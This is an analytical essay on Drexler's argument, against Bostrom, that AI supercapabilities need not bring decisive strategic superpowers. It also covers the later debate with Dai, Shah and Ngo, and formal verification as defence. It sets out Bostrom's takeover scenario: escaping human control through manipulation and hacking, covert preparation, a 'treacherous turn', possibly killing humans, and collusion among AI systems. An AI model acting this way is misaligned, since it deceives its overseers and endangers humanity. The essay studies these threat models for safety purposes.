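# Drexler's argument that supercapabilities do not entail strategic superpowers

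## Bostrom's superpowers and Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argues that an AI system could be enormously capable by present standards and still be unable to dominate the world. He calls such a capability a "supercapability", regardless of who else has it, and contrasts it with a "superpower", a term he took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom defines superintelligence as AI that far exceeds human performance at almost all intellectual tasks. He worries that the first such system could take over the world, and that any attempt to stop it would then fail.

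### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom says such a system has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other areas large enough to let its holder take complete control of the world. A government or a company could also have one. In *Superintelligence 7*, her notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) separates his question of whether any one AI project will get that far ahead from his question of whether it will use its lead to set up a "singleton", a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems.

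A strategic advantage depends on what capabilities everyone else has. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be today.

States have held large leads before and chosen not to exploit them. After 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international agency would have governed nuclear technology. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the plan collapsed when Stalin saw that the Soviet side would be outvoted. Bostrom expects less restraint from an AI, because people are reluctant to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, while a system without that aversion would take the gamble whenever the expected payoff was favourable.

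### Six tasks

Intelligence has to turn into control somehow, and chapter 6 of the book is Bostrom's account of how. He picks out six tasks that would matter most to an AI seeking to take over, and he calls sufficient skill at any of them a "cognitive superpower". Grace lists them with their uses in *Superintelligence 8* (2014), her notes on the chapter:

- Intelligence amplification is skill at AI research itself. An AI that has it can raise its own intelligence, and so acquire other skills that it lacks.
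- Strategizing would let the AI pursue distant goals and overcome opposition on the way. The skills involved include forecasting and long-range planning, as *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) notes in its summary of the same chapter.
- Social manipulation would let it talk its way out of human control, win supporters, and steer people towards the courses of action it prefers.
- Hacking would give it stolen computing hardware, money and infrastructure, and a second way out of confinement.
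- Technology research could yield military force, surveillance and transport into space.
- Economic productivity would earn money, which the AI could spend on all the rest.

An AI would not need to start with all six superpowers. Grace gives the example of a system that is good at AI research but poor with people, which could build itself social skills. In the discussion under her notes, one reader added that a brilliant manipulator could persuade human AI researchers to amplify its intelligence, and a rich AI could hire them. Money may be harder to use this way. When another reader imagined a trading system that came to own trillions of dollars, someone replied that the world would close its stock markets rather than tolerate it. People could also react to an AI using most of the other superpowers, since each is useful against other people.

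The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review of the book Grace quotes, doubted that intelligence reliably converts into power. Bostrom had argued from human evolution that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity over other apes brought our species a huge gain in power. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He wrote that Bostrom compares a supercomputer and us to a man and a mouse, and asked whether the right comparison might be an elephant and a mouse. This is a fair objection to the evolutionary analogy, but it weakens the case for the six tasks less, because Bostrom describes them by what they achieve, and an AI that can steal hardware and design weapons has power regardless of how brain size relates to power.

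### From seed AI to takeover

Bostrom combines these skills in a takeover scenario with four phases. In the first, which he calls pre-criticality, researchers build a "seed AI", a system that can help improve its own design. It becomes steadily more useful for this, but the researchers still do most of the work.

The second phase is recursive self-improvement. The AI is now the main contributor to its own progress, a point that Bostrom calls "crossover", according to *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's notes on an earlier chapter. An intelligence explosion follows, in which each improvement makes the AI better at finding the next one and its abilities increase rapidly. It may also develop any superpowers it still lacks.

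In the next phase, covert preparation, the AI works out a robust long-term plan, behaves well, and escapes human control if it needs to. Bostrom argues that an AI without a decisive strategic advantage has reason to hide its intentions until nobody can resist, and he calls the eventual switch a "treacherous turn". In the last phase, overt implementation, the AI carries out the plan openly. It might begin by killing the humans to remove the opposition.

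The last two phases work only if no system comparable to the AI exists. Hiding a plan from several systems of equal ability, some of them assigned to look for such plans, would be much harder than hiding it from people. The scenario's plausibility therefore depends heavily on Bostrom's reasons for thinking that the first system to go through an intelligence explosion might have no equals.

His answer is speed. Sebastian Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critical paper, restates the model behind it. The rate at which a system's intelligence $I$ grows equals the effort that goes into improving it, which Bostrom calls optimization power ($O$), divided by the system's resistance to improvement, or recalcitrance ($R$):

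$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Once the system works on itself, the effort rises with its intelligence. Let $O = \alpha I + \beta$, where $\alpha I$ is the system's own contribution and $\beta$ that of outside researchers, and hold $R$ at a constant $k$. Then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\alpha I + \beta}{k}$$

and intelligence grows exponentially. Well past crossover, when $\beta$ hardly matters, it doubles at a fixed interval.

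If one of two projects on this same curve is six months ahead, its advantage depends on how fast intelligence grows. If intelligence doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.4 times as intelligent as the follower, which is only a comfortable margin. If it doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes the leader 64 times as intelligent. Bostrom looked at historical technology races and found that leading projects were typically between a few months and a few years ahead of the next, so he thinks an ordinary lead could become decisive if takeoff is fast enough. Grace explains that this holds even if the second project starts its takeoff before the first has finished. Ideas leaking to rivals would narrow the gap, and regulators might too.

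Benthall objects that recalcitrance may not stay constant. A system might make the easy discoveries first and then have to search longer for each new one. If recalcitrance rises linearly with intelligence, as effort does, growth settles into a steady linear pace, there is no explosion, and a six-month lead matters less and less. Benthall concedes that this argument is not decisive, since nobody has established how recalcitrance behaves at high levels of intelligence. But it does show that the disagreement is about the speed of growth. Grace observes that people who doubt that one project will dictate the future often do not expect any project to overtake the rest of the world in less than a month.

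### What makes a superpower "super"

On page 104, Bostrom adds that an agent has one of these superpowers only if its capabilities in that area "substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of the global civilization". He concludes that at most one agent can have a particular superpower at a time.

At most one agent can have a hacking superpower, because having it means surpassing everybody else combined. If two agents both had it, each would have to be better at hacking than the other, which is impossible. There may also be no agent who has it. Three equally brilliant hackers would each face combined opposition twice as strong as themselves, so none would have the superpower, even if all three could break into any computer that existed in 2014.

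Bostrom's readers noticed this in the autumn of 2014, two years before Drexler began to write his report. Grace wrote in her summary of the chapter that the superpowers "are relative to other nearby agents" and repeated the condition about the rest of civilization. A week earlier, in her notes on decisive strategic advantage, she had written that all the copies of an AI program together might far surpass the rest of humanity, and the AI could still have no strategic advantage, because different parties across society might control different copies. She called this the usual outcome when a new technology arrives.

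### AI research as a set of tasks

Drexler is best known for his earlier work on nanotechnology. In his 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, he recalled discussing AI safety around 1990 with Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research who chaired his doctoral committee, and admitted to "decades of procrastination" over writing up his ideas. He wrote them up in a series of shared Google Docs between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among people working on AI safety. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, published the collection in January 2019. By then he and Bostrom worked across the hall from each other. The report has forty loosely connected sections, many only a few pages long, which draw heavily on one another.

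Drexler argues that earlier work on advanced AI started from the wrong model. The people who first thought about advanced AI had none to study, so they started from human beings, the intelligence they knew, and abstracted a rational agent with goals. By the late 2010s, people had better evidence to work from, because they could see that AI systems come from research and development.

The report's central argument is that advances in AI will make it possible to automate all human tasks, bit by bit. Since the AI research tasks that machines cannot yet do are human tasks, these advances will also make it possible to gradually automate AI research and speed it up. Drexler could already point to systems that designed neural networks better than human specialists did. He expected human insight to remain necessary for some time, but thought that putting an insight to use would take less and less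 labour.

Drexler's account includes an intelligence explosion, in which better AI tools speed up AI research, which in turn produces better tools. His argument therefore doesn't depend on Benthall's doubts about runaway progress. In his version, developers and their tools improve a whole body of technology, so there is no need for a seed AI, a single system that rewrites itself.

### Services and agents

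Drexler says this research produces services. An AI service is a system that delivers a bounded result for some task, with bounded resources and in bounded time. His favourite example is machine translation, where the system takes text in one language, produces text in another, and is then finished. A superb translator would need to know chemistry to translate a chemistry book, and history and human motives to translate a novel. One can imagine a translator that knows more about the world than any person does. Yet developers who trained it for quality and efficiency would be pushing it to use all its computation on the translation at hand. Drexler counts such a system as superintelligent, but he sees little to gain from describing it as an agent with preferences about the future of the world.

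Building a translator, or a system for any other purpose, is also a bounded task. Drexler breaks such work down into further services, including interpreting what people ask for, suggesting designs, testing the results and monitoring systems in use. A growing collection of services that includes the service of developing new ones can eventually do whatever people want done. He calls this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, and in the talk he said that the C in CAIS plays the role of the G in AGI, artificial general intelligence. Because the generality belongs to the whole collection, a translator doesn't need the machinery for building other AI systems. Its developers can test it thoroughly before release because it does not keep redesigning itself.

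Unlike an AI service, an AGI agent is a unified system that can do almost any task and pursues long-range goals of its own. Bostrom's seed AI grows into one. Many services are also agents in a modest sense. A self-driving car plans and acts, but only to complete a trip. In his talk, Drexler chose a harder case, AI for war. Machines might well handle battlefield tactics, where speed counts. Strategy unfolds more slowly, and he expected commanders to ask for a range of plans, each with its likely civilian deaths and effect on world opinion. He expected them to make the choice themselves because they would not want to give up their power.

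Drexler's argument does not rule out AGI agents, and he says that advanced services would make them easier to build. He also warns that a learning system released on the internet to maximize money could do real harm. But he claims that people will already be using superintelligent services for research, planning and security by the time somebody builds an AGI agent, whereas in Bostrom's scenario the first such agent gains its abilities in a world that has nothing like them. Critics dispute whether a collection of services could match a unified agent.

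## Drexler's distinction between supercapabilities and superpowers

Drexler makes the argument in Section 31 of his report, in little more than a page. He builds it on two passages from Bostrom's chapter on superpowers. On page 93, Bostrom writes that a system has a superpower if it "sufficiently excels" at one of the six tasks, and that a full-blown superintelligence would "greatly excel at all of these tasks". Eleven pages later, he explains that he means excelling relative to others, and that the agent must substantially exceed everyone else in the world combined. A reader who saw only the first passage would think a superpower was just a very high level of skill.

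Drexler describes a supercapability as "(merely) enormous by present standards", so whether a system has one depends only on the technology. He calls supercapabilities "robust consequences of superintelligence", since a superintelligence will by definition far exceed today's hackers and strategists. A superpower also requires that nobody else has anything comparable, which may or may not be the case. Drexler calls such outcomes "path-dependent and potentially subject to choice". They depend on the order in which people develop and deploy AI systems, which people may be able to influence.

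Even the inference from superintelligence to supercapabilities holds only for a system that is superintelligent in Bostrom's general sense, or for a whole collection of services. Drexler's superintelligent translator, for example, can't hack anything. Bostrom also notes in an endnote that an AI doing technology research may need laboratory equipment if modelling can't replace experiments. How good it is at that task would then depend partly on its situation too.

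### A worked example

Nobody has a good scale for these abilities. Bostrom imagines learning that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455, and says we would still have no idea what it could do. Benthall objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a way that can be quantified. Invented scores are still useful for ranking these abilities.

Suppose the world has ten first-rate human hacking teams, each with a score of 1, and scores add up when groups work together. AI system A then arrives with a score of 100, followed by B with 60 and C with 50. Later, A improves to 1,000.

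| Situation | A's score | Everyone else combined | Does A have the hacking superpower? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faces only the human teams | 100 | 10 | Yes |
| B and C have arrived | 100 | 120 | No |
| A has improved | 1,000 | 120 | Yes |

Once B and C have arrived, all three systems have supercapabilities, since even the weakest is fifty times as good as the best human team. None of them has a superpower, because A faces a combined score of 120, B faces 160 and C faces 170. A has lost its superpower without getting any worse at hacking, and it regains the superpower only by pulling far ahead, which leaves B and C as capable as they were before. Some cases are unclear because Bostrom doesn't say how large a margin counts as "substantially" more. If A had improved only to 125, it would exceed the others combined, but not by much.

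To have the economic productivity superpower, an AI would have to produce well over half of the world's output. Bostrom points out that a specialized AI could earn its owners several billion dollars a year and still fall four orders of magnitude short of the rest of the world economy.

The proof that two agents cannot both have the same superpower takes two lines. Let $a$ and $b$ be their capabilities at the task, and let $r \ge 0$ be what everybody else adds. If both agents had the superpower, then

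$$a > b + r \ge b$$

$$b > a + r \ge a$$

and the two lines contradict each other. Scores don't have to add up neatly for this to work. It is enough that a group is at least as capable as its strongest member.

Drexler slightly overstates the result when he introduces Section 31 by saying that an AI system can have cognitive superpowers "only if others do not", because the limit applies to each task separately. One AI could have the hacking superpower while another had the social manipulation superpower, and it is hard to say in general which would win a conflict.

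### What Drexler concedes

Drexler grants much of what Bostrom fears before drawing his distinction. He writes in Section 31.2 that applying AI to AI research could produce swift intelligence amplification and give the first contender in a race to develop AI a large lead over the second. If that lead covered strategically critical tasks, such as hacking, planning or weapons research, it could be decisive.

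This is a serious concession, because Drexler's own model depends on automated AI research. The leader could be a company or a government rather than an AGI agent, if it used AI services to improve its AI services faster than anyone else. In Section 34 he adds that strong capabilities could become concentrated in one leading group if developers kept their best tools to themselves while progress accelerated steeply.

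A lead over second place is not in itself a superpower, however. If a leader scores 100 and nine rivals score 12 each, the leader is more than eight times as capable as its nearest rival, but the rivals' combined score is 108. The number of serious rivals therefore matters as well as the distance to the closest one. Drexler says that a large gap over second place could be decisive, and he does not say that the leader must also exceed everyone else combined.

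In Section 33, Drexler says he expects any particular AI system to exist among others whose combined abilities exceed its own. If he is right, no single system could have a superpower, though an organisation that owned many systems still might. He doesn't argue for this forecast in Section 31, and his conclusion there doesn't depend on it.

### Correction or restatement?

The argument in Section 31 is valid. To show that superintelligence does not entail a superpower, Drexler needs only one possible case in which an agent has superintelligence but not the superpower, and two equally capable superintelligences provide it. But the conclusion is weak, because it would still be true if the first superintelligence were 99% likely to have all six superpowers. Section 31 therefore does not contradict Bostrom, who writes that a project controlling the first superintelligence would *probably* have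 a decisive strategic advantage.

Bostrom himself draws the distinction in the pages before his definition, where he separates the absolute size of an agent's abilities from their size relative to those of agents with conflicting goals. He says that above a fairly low threshold, absolute ability matters little for an agent without competitors, because such an agent can develop whatever else it needs. He also specifies that his takeover scenario happens in a world where the AI has no peers yet. Like Grace, Benthall saw the point before Drexler published. In the first proposition of his reconstruction of the book's argument, he wrote that the winning system must be intelligent enough "relative to other intelligent systems".

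Bostrom's wording on page 93 does need correcting, though. In the part of his sentence about excelling at all the tasks that Drexler doesn't quote, Bostrom writes that a full-blown superintelligence "would thus have the full panoply of all six superpowers". If only one agent at a time can have each superpower, then two full-blown superintelligences can never exist at once. Bostrom can't mean that, since he defines superintelligence by comparison with humans.

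In an endnote to page 104, he says that it may sometimes be useful to speak of two AIs as each having the same superpower, measured against all of human civilization but not against the other AI. This resolves the problem with the sentence on page 93, but it weakens the meaning of "superpower". An AI with a superpower in this looser sense can outmatch humanity, but it may or may not be able to beat the other AI.

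Some summaries of the book omit the relative condition. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university seminar's outline of the central argument, includes a premise called "Superpower", which states that a seed superintelligence has the means to bring any resources on Earth, including humans, under its control. The premise doesn't mention competing systems. *Superintelligence Safety* introduces the superpowers as abilities that a superintelligence could have, and later explains that humanity fails to stop such a system because the system is far smarter than all humans combined. This explanation compares the AI with humanity but doesn't consider other AIs that might oppose it.

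*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of positions in the debate, presents a more careful case for a decisive strategic advantage. This case is explicitly about a "lead actor" whose advantage AI could make permanent. The survey quotes Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who compare a state with "sole possession of superintelligence" to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They specify that no other actor has superintelligence, which is the fact about the situation that Drexler asks for.

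The argument is partly about words, since anyone who always remembered Bostrom's definition could do without the term "supercapability". The term is useful in practice because it exposes a missing premise. Someone who argues that a superintelligent system would take over the world has to explain, with evidence, why nobody else would have comparable systems. Evidence that the system would be brilliant isn't enough. Bostrom uses the relative definition to explain why the speed of takeoff matters, while Drexler uses it to suggest that people could choose to arrange matters so that no one gets a superpower.

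### Winning without a superpower

A world without superpowers isn't necessarily safe. In Section 31, Drexler doesn't claim that it is, and he doesn't work through the counterexamples, but they follow easily from the definition.

One problem is that opponents may not combine. When A scores 100, B 60, C 50 and the human teams 10, as in the earlier example, A does not have a superpower because the others together score 120. But if C and the humans stay out while A defeats B and takes over its computers, and A can use everything B had, A then scores 160 against a remaining 60. A now has a superpower, though it did not need one to begin the attack. Whether the others would have stopped A depends on whether they noticed the danger, trusted one another and acted in time, which the scores do not measure.

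The conquest of the Aztecs is a good example. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with a few hundred Spaniards, who could not have defeated everyone there combined. He took the Aztec capital in 1521 with the help of tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other local allies, many of whom had their own reasons for fighting the Aztecs.

A weaker actor could also do enormous damage if attack is much easier than defence. If blocking an attack takes ten times as much capability as launching it, stopping C, the weakest of the three systems, would take a score of 500, but everybody else together has only 170. C might not be able to rule the world afterwards, but it could still cause a catastrophe. Nuclear weapons already create a somewhat similar situation, since several states could destroy a rival's cities even though none of them is stronger than the rest of the world combined.

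Systems that look like rivals might also cooperate. If A, B and C worked together against humanity, their combined score would be 210 against humanity's 10, and they would effectively be a single agent with a superpower. In Section 20, which he recommends as further reading for Section 31, Drexler argues that collusion between superintelligent systems is fragile and that developers could easily disrupt it. The distinction between supercapabilities and superpowers does not by itself support that claim.

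A superpower doesn't guarantee victory either. Bostrom allows that a large enough collection of humanlike minds might have the economic superpower and still be poor at strategy. It could own most of the world's wealth and lose it to a cleverer opponent. Superpowers are an imperfect measure of who could take over, although an agent with all six would be very hard to resist.

### The argument's place in the report

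Drexler sees serious risks in a world of AI services. In Section 14, "The AI-services model brings ample risks", he warns that people could use advanced services to build general, autonomous, self-modifying agents, which might threaten human existence if nobody constrained them properly. Services could also make malicious people more dangerous, though he thinks the same services could help others detect and stop these people.

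Drexler also lists harms that require neither malice nor the power to outmatch the rest of the world. A service that is useful to one person may threaten another's job, privacy or military security. Companies already use AI to make games more addictive and to tune messages for appeal regardless of truth, and he expects enormous scope for systems that please the people they harm. He also worries that services that are harmless separately could start to behave like an agent when connected, and he asks for more research on how to prevent this.

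In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, his review of the report after the arrival of GPT-4, Drexler wrote that large language models had made the risks in Section 14 "more concrete and urgent". He also said that, under his model, dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge fairly easily, and perhaps unavoidably. He did not revisit Section 31, because he skipped Sections 26 to 37 as outside the focus of the review or too broad and forward-looking to summarize.

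Those sections may be less central to his thinking than the early ones. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a detailed summary of the report, had read earlier drafts and discussed them with Drexler. His impression was that the early chapters represent Drexler's core models, while the later ones mostly respond to particular arguments or draw out specific implications. Section 31 fits this description because it responds to people who infer world domination too quickly from great ability. Its argument would be equally good if every advanced AI were an AGI agent, so one could accept either the argument or the services model without the other.

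Drexler mainly uses the distinction in Section 32, where he argues that a well-prepared world could coexist with superintelligent agents that do not share its values. He cites Section 31 for the claim that in such a world "mere superintelligence would not confer superpowers". That is true if the preparations are good enough, since a newly built agent would then face defenders with supercapabilities of their own. But Section 31 shows only that such a world is possible. The claim is reassuring only if the defenders would acquire and deploy their supercapabilities before a hostile agent could act.

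## Would defences be ready before dangerous agents arrive?

In Section 32, Drexler argues that defences could be ready before dangerous agents arrive. Superintelligent services can exist before any AGI agent does, and people can use them to strengthen the world's defences. He calls this period "unopposed preparation" because no hostile superintelligent agent will be working against them yet. The defences can then constrain any dangerous agents that come later, so that their supercapabilities would not give them superpowers.

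The plan doesn't require anyone to have aligned an AGI agent. Drexler wants defences that hold whatever the agents want.

### Four measures

World order already depends on defensive services such as police forces, military intelligence and arms control. Drexler thinks a leading problem today is that nominally defensive systems can often be used to attack. In what political scientists call the security dilemma, a state that arms for its own protection alarms its neighbours, who arm in turn, and everyone may end up less safe. Drexler imagines superintelligent services that could provide security without threatening anybody.

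The work would begin with a simulated design contest. A red team of AI systems would look for ways to attack, and a blue team would design defences against them. Drexler would have the simulated physics favour the attackers, who might get better weapons than anyone could really build. He would give the defenders far more resources, as they would have in reality if the world prepared early. A defence that survives under these rules should have a wide margin of safety. Drexler acknowledges that a thorough contest would have to cover nearly every possible technology, at least on paper, because the defenders could otherwise lose to a weapon nobody had thought of.

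People would then build the winning defences before they needed them, with more equipment and computing power than they expected to use. Surveillance would establish an upper limit on what each untrusted actor could physically do. If the watchers could confirm that an AI had no way to make missiles, for example, they would not need to know what it intended. Finally, physical security measures would block any threats that appeared. Crude measures might strictly limit the physical resources anyone could control, but Drexler expects that well-designed ones could be milder.

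The measures are political as well as technical, because someone has to run the surveillance and decide what counts as a threat. Drexler sets aside the "thorny, path-dependent questions" about what people would want and accept. He also criticizes the idea of letting a benevolent AGI agent take control of the world, partly because powerful actors would try to stop it before it succeeded. The same actors might also try to stop a worldwide security system, unless they had helped design it.

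### Where would the time come from?

Critics disputed what Drexler builds on Section 31, but not its distinction between supercapabilities and superpowers. Wei Dai, a programmer who has long written about AI safety, said in the 2019 discussion under Shah's summary of the report that he did not understand where the period of unopposed preparation would come from. Once powerful services existed, somebody could connect several of them into an AGI agent, or hire services to design one. If people did this as soon as they could, dangerous agents would appear at almost the same time as the services meant to prepare for them. Drexler argues only that services *can* come before agents, but his plan needs services to come early enough for people to design defences and build them around the world.

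Drexler argued elsewhere in the report that AGI agents offer no compelling value, because services could do the same work with less risk. Dai answered that for many people, a chance to take over the world before the defences were ready would be a compelling motive by itself. Drexler's plan could strengthen this motive, since anyone who knew the defences were coming would have a reason to act first.

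Shah suggested, on Drexler's behalf, that an AGI agent would not let its builder take over, because it would not be much more capable than the services everyone else had. People might still try to take over using services alone, but he thought Drexler was only addressing accidents with AGI agents. Dai replied that this made Section 32 hard to explain, because if agents are no stronger than services, police and armies equipped with services could deal with them without special preparations. Drexler therefore seemed to expect agents to be dangerous and to arrive late. The best reason Dai could find for the delay was a remark in the report that AGI, unlike AI services, would require conceptual breakthroughs.

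Shah suggested that long-range planning might be the missing breakthrough, since existing methods produced systems that optimized over limited periods. A long project could be divided between a service that spends an hour making a plan and another that carries out the next step. Both tasks are bounded, and Shah at first claimed that the combination would not have the subgoals that make AGI agents dangerous, such as acquiring resources and resisting interference. Dai asked what would happen if someone requested a cure for cancer. The planner might return a plan that involved deceiving people or causing human extinction, and the other service would carry it out. A human reviewer could reject the plan, but someone in a hurry to build an agent might leave the reviewer out.

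Shah admitted that he had "definitely said the wrong thing". He said the dangerous subgoals would be in the plan rather than in either service. He felt this would be easier to address, but couldn't say why.

Dai then asked whether this was an important crux that Drexler had failed to argue for convincingly. Shah agreed that it was, and that the arguments were "not sufficiently strong that everyone should believe Eric's position", but he listed six sections of the report that he thought gave it some support. Dai objected that most of them showed only that agents would not come *before* services. The exception was Section 13, where Drexler argues that an AGI agent is more complex because all its abilities must fit into one autonomous, self-modifying system. Dai still did not see why it would be hard to connect a planner to an executor and give them internet access. Shah replied that Drexler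 would not call the result an AGI agent, because nobody had trained the whole system to pursue a single long-term goal, and people could still inspect its plans. He conceded that this didn't clearly solve any major problem.

Dai has the stronger argument here. If somebody can assemble a dangerous system from services, defenders are no longer preparing unopposed, whether or not that system meets Drexler's definition of an AGI agent. But Dai hasn't shown that a delay is impossible, and defenders would need less time if they began planning before their services became superintelligent.

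He also doubted that protective services would arrive before harmful ones. Many protective services seem to require broad judgement, for instance about how a new technology will affect society, whereas a narrow technical problem-solver might be enough to design a weapon.

### Would unified agents replace services?

Shah also objected to Drexler's model because he expected a unified agent to outperform separate services at most tasks once somebody could build one. Developers can train one system "end to end" on a whole task or build separate parts for each stage, and the end-to-end approach had won in computer vision and language processing. Shah still expected services to come first, because they work with less computing power. On this view, defenders get time to prepare, but they eventually face an agent that is better than the tools they prepared with.

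Drexler replied by email, and Shah published extracts with his permission. Drexler blamed the belief in superior agents on "an illusion of simplicity". He argued that people imagine general intelligence inside a closed box and forget that the box must contain some mechanism for combining its abilities, which could presumably combine services too. He also denied that anyone could train a single system end to end on everything, because broad ability involves many tasks with different inputs and outputs. He expected few direct links between skills such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek.

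Shah accepted that a modular system would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but thought that a single opaque system would outperform it on any particular task, given enough data, computing power and model size. If developers linked services more closely to keep up, the services would become harder to inspect. He suspected that the sparse links between skills reflected the limits of human minds, but did not know how to argue for this.

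Two years later, Shah described a pattern in which unified systems take over more tasks as computing power and data grow, while structured systems handle the most complex tasks at any given time. This somewhat supports Drexler's argument, since designing the world's defences would be among the most complex tasks. But Shah expected the pattern to last only until AI was slightly beyond human level, and he made no prediction after that.

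Richard Ngo, also an AI safety researcher, argued in *Comments on CAIS* (2019) that powerful individual services are hard to make safe, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He thought that many tasks do not divide neatly. To write his comments, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it as he went. A service that coordinated all the others would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to follow plans for a long time, so it could itself be dangerous.

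Ngo was sympathetic to Drexler's claim that services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before a single superhuman AGI existed. But he suspected that these services would never become fully general and that research on agents would eventually overtake them, leaving the world with plenty of time to prepare but inadequate tools. Shah answered that, given a long enough delay, people could use services to build global systems that controlled new agents, much as governments control most people today. Ngo thought this would take better international coordination than he expected. He added that years of harmless AI services would probably convince people that the warnings about AI had been wrong.

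Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar objection to Drexler. He expected that either the separate services would fail to "capture the heart of intelligence", or one of them would contain enough AGI to bring back the whole alignment problem. This is a particular problem for the design contest, because a blue team that could anticipate superintelligent attacks would have to be superintelligent too. Drexler relies on giving the components bounded jobs and having rival systems criticize their work, rather than on limiting their intelligence. His approach assumes that the rivals won't collude.

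### What language models changed

Drexler published his report a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2. He had imagined specialized systems for specialized services, but developers went on to train foundation models, large models that learn from very broad data and that anyone with access can adapt to particular tasks.

In 2023, Matthew Barnett, who researches the future of AI, argued that this called for an update to Drexler's model. If automating each task in the economy cost \$1 trillion, he reasoned, companies would automate tasks slowly, starting with the most profitable. But if developers could spend \$999 billion on one general model and adapt it to each task for another \$1 billion, automating a thousand tasks would cost about \$2 trillion instead of \$1,000 trillion. There might be almost no automation until the general model existed, and then it might spread very quickly.

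This makes unopposed preparation harder. If somebody can turn the model that can design defences into an attacker, both abilities may arrive together. Barnett did see a possible benefit in the high cost of training, which would leave only a few firms at the frontier and make development easier to control. He also warned that a flaw in one foundation model could spread to all the services based on it, possibly including defensive ones.

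In his own review that year, Drexler conceded that general agents might be "more directly accessible than previously thought" and that people would probably develop them even though services had reduced their value. He also said that language models had "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut Section 13 by showing that one system could have many abilities. Section 13 was the only place where Dai had found an argument that AGI agents would be harder to build than services, so the delay Drexler hoped for has less support than it had in 2019.

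By 2026, companies were selling tools for the kind of assembly that Dai had described. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which Boris Cherny of Anthropic had the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 examine the code of a toolkit for building AI agents. He got 16 sets of proposed bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Drexler regards such agents as support for his model. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an overview of two years of his essays, he writes that "agentic" systems organize work on particular tasks and do not pursue goals of their own. That description fits Cherny's agent. But this shows that people usually give agents bounded tasks, and Dai worried that somebody would choose not to.

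### Can proofs stop a superintelligent hacker?

Drexler's report gives one example of a strong defence that already existed. He notes in Section 32 that practical operating systems can offer "mathematically provable, hence unhackable" security guarantees, and he cites seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. seL4's developers used formal verification, meaning that they wrote a precise specification of what the code should do and then proved, with software that checks each step, that the code meets it.

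Such a proof holds however smart the attacker is. Hackers usually get in by finding a mistake that the defenders missed, and if the code contains no such mistake, even a superintelligent hacker can't find one. An AI might still have Bostrom's hacking superpower, but fewer computers would be vulnerable to it.

But "unhackable" is too strong. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs apply only if the hardware works and has not been tampered with, about 340 lines of low-level code on ARM processors are correct, and devices that can write directly to memory do not misbehave. The proof also leaves out about 1,200 lines of code that start the system. The proof that secrets do not leak excludes timing channels. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) gives a simple example. When one program uses memory, it changes what is in the processor's cache.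 Another program can then time its own memory accesses to work out which parts the first program used. In June 2026, researchers were still working on a proof that seL4 prevents this.

A superintelligent attacker would presumably concentrate on these gaps. It could also attack the programs that run on the kernel. The kernel can stop a compromised email program from interfering with the rest of the machine, but the attacker can still read the email.

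Drexler's example was also hard to repeat, because verifying seL4 took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In the project described there, Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties for 123 open-source libraries, and Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, reports that Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs. This is good evidence for Drexler's claim that AI services can strengthen defences, since human experts could not have done so much work at a reasonable cost.

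The proofs are narrower than the number of libraries suggests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 small programs that developers use to feed random inputs into the libraries and look for crashes. Random testing tries only some inputs, whereas Claude proved that these programs would exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs apply to a model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. Eight days later, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) reported a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, a processor design that is harder to model but much more widely used.

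A program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing. Banking software, for example, might send money to the wrong account because its designers forgot to require a check. As Tolmach and Klaus point out, a proof establishes only that a model of the code meets its specification, so as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing good specifications. Proofs about code also don't stop an attacker who persuades an employee to reveal a password or breaks the cryptography that the code relies on.

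Most software has no such proof, and AI is also good at finding its flaws. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown, serious flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting. Anthropic's staff ran this test before releasing the model, which made it a small case of unopposed preparation, in which people used a new capability for defence before outsiders could use that model to attack. But this head start ended at the release, and finding a flaw protects nobody until maintainers fix it and users install the fix.

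### Preparing late

Drexler now expects AI models to produce more and more code with proofs that it is correct. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he extends the idea from software to whole economies. He argues that AI will greatly increase what people can design and build, and that states could use this capacity to deploy defensive systems so quickly and on such a scale that attacking would be pointless. States would also need ways to inspect one another for threats without exposing their other secrets.

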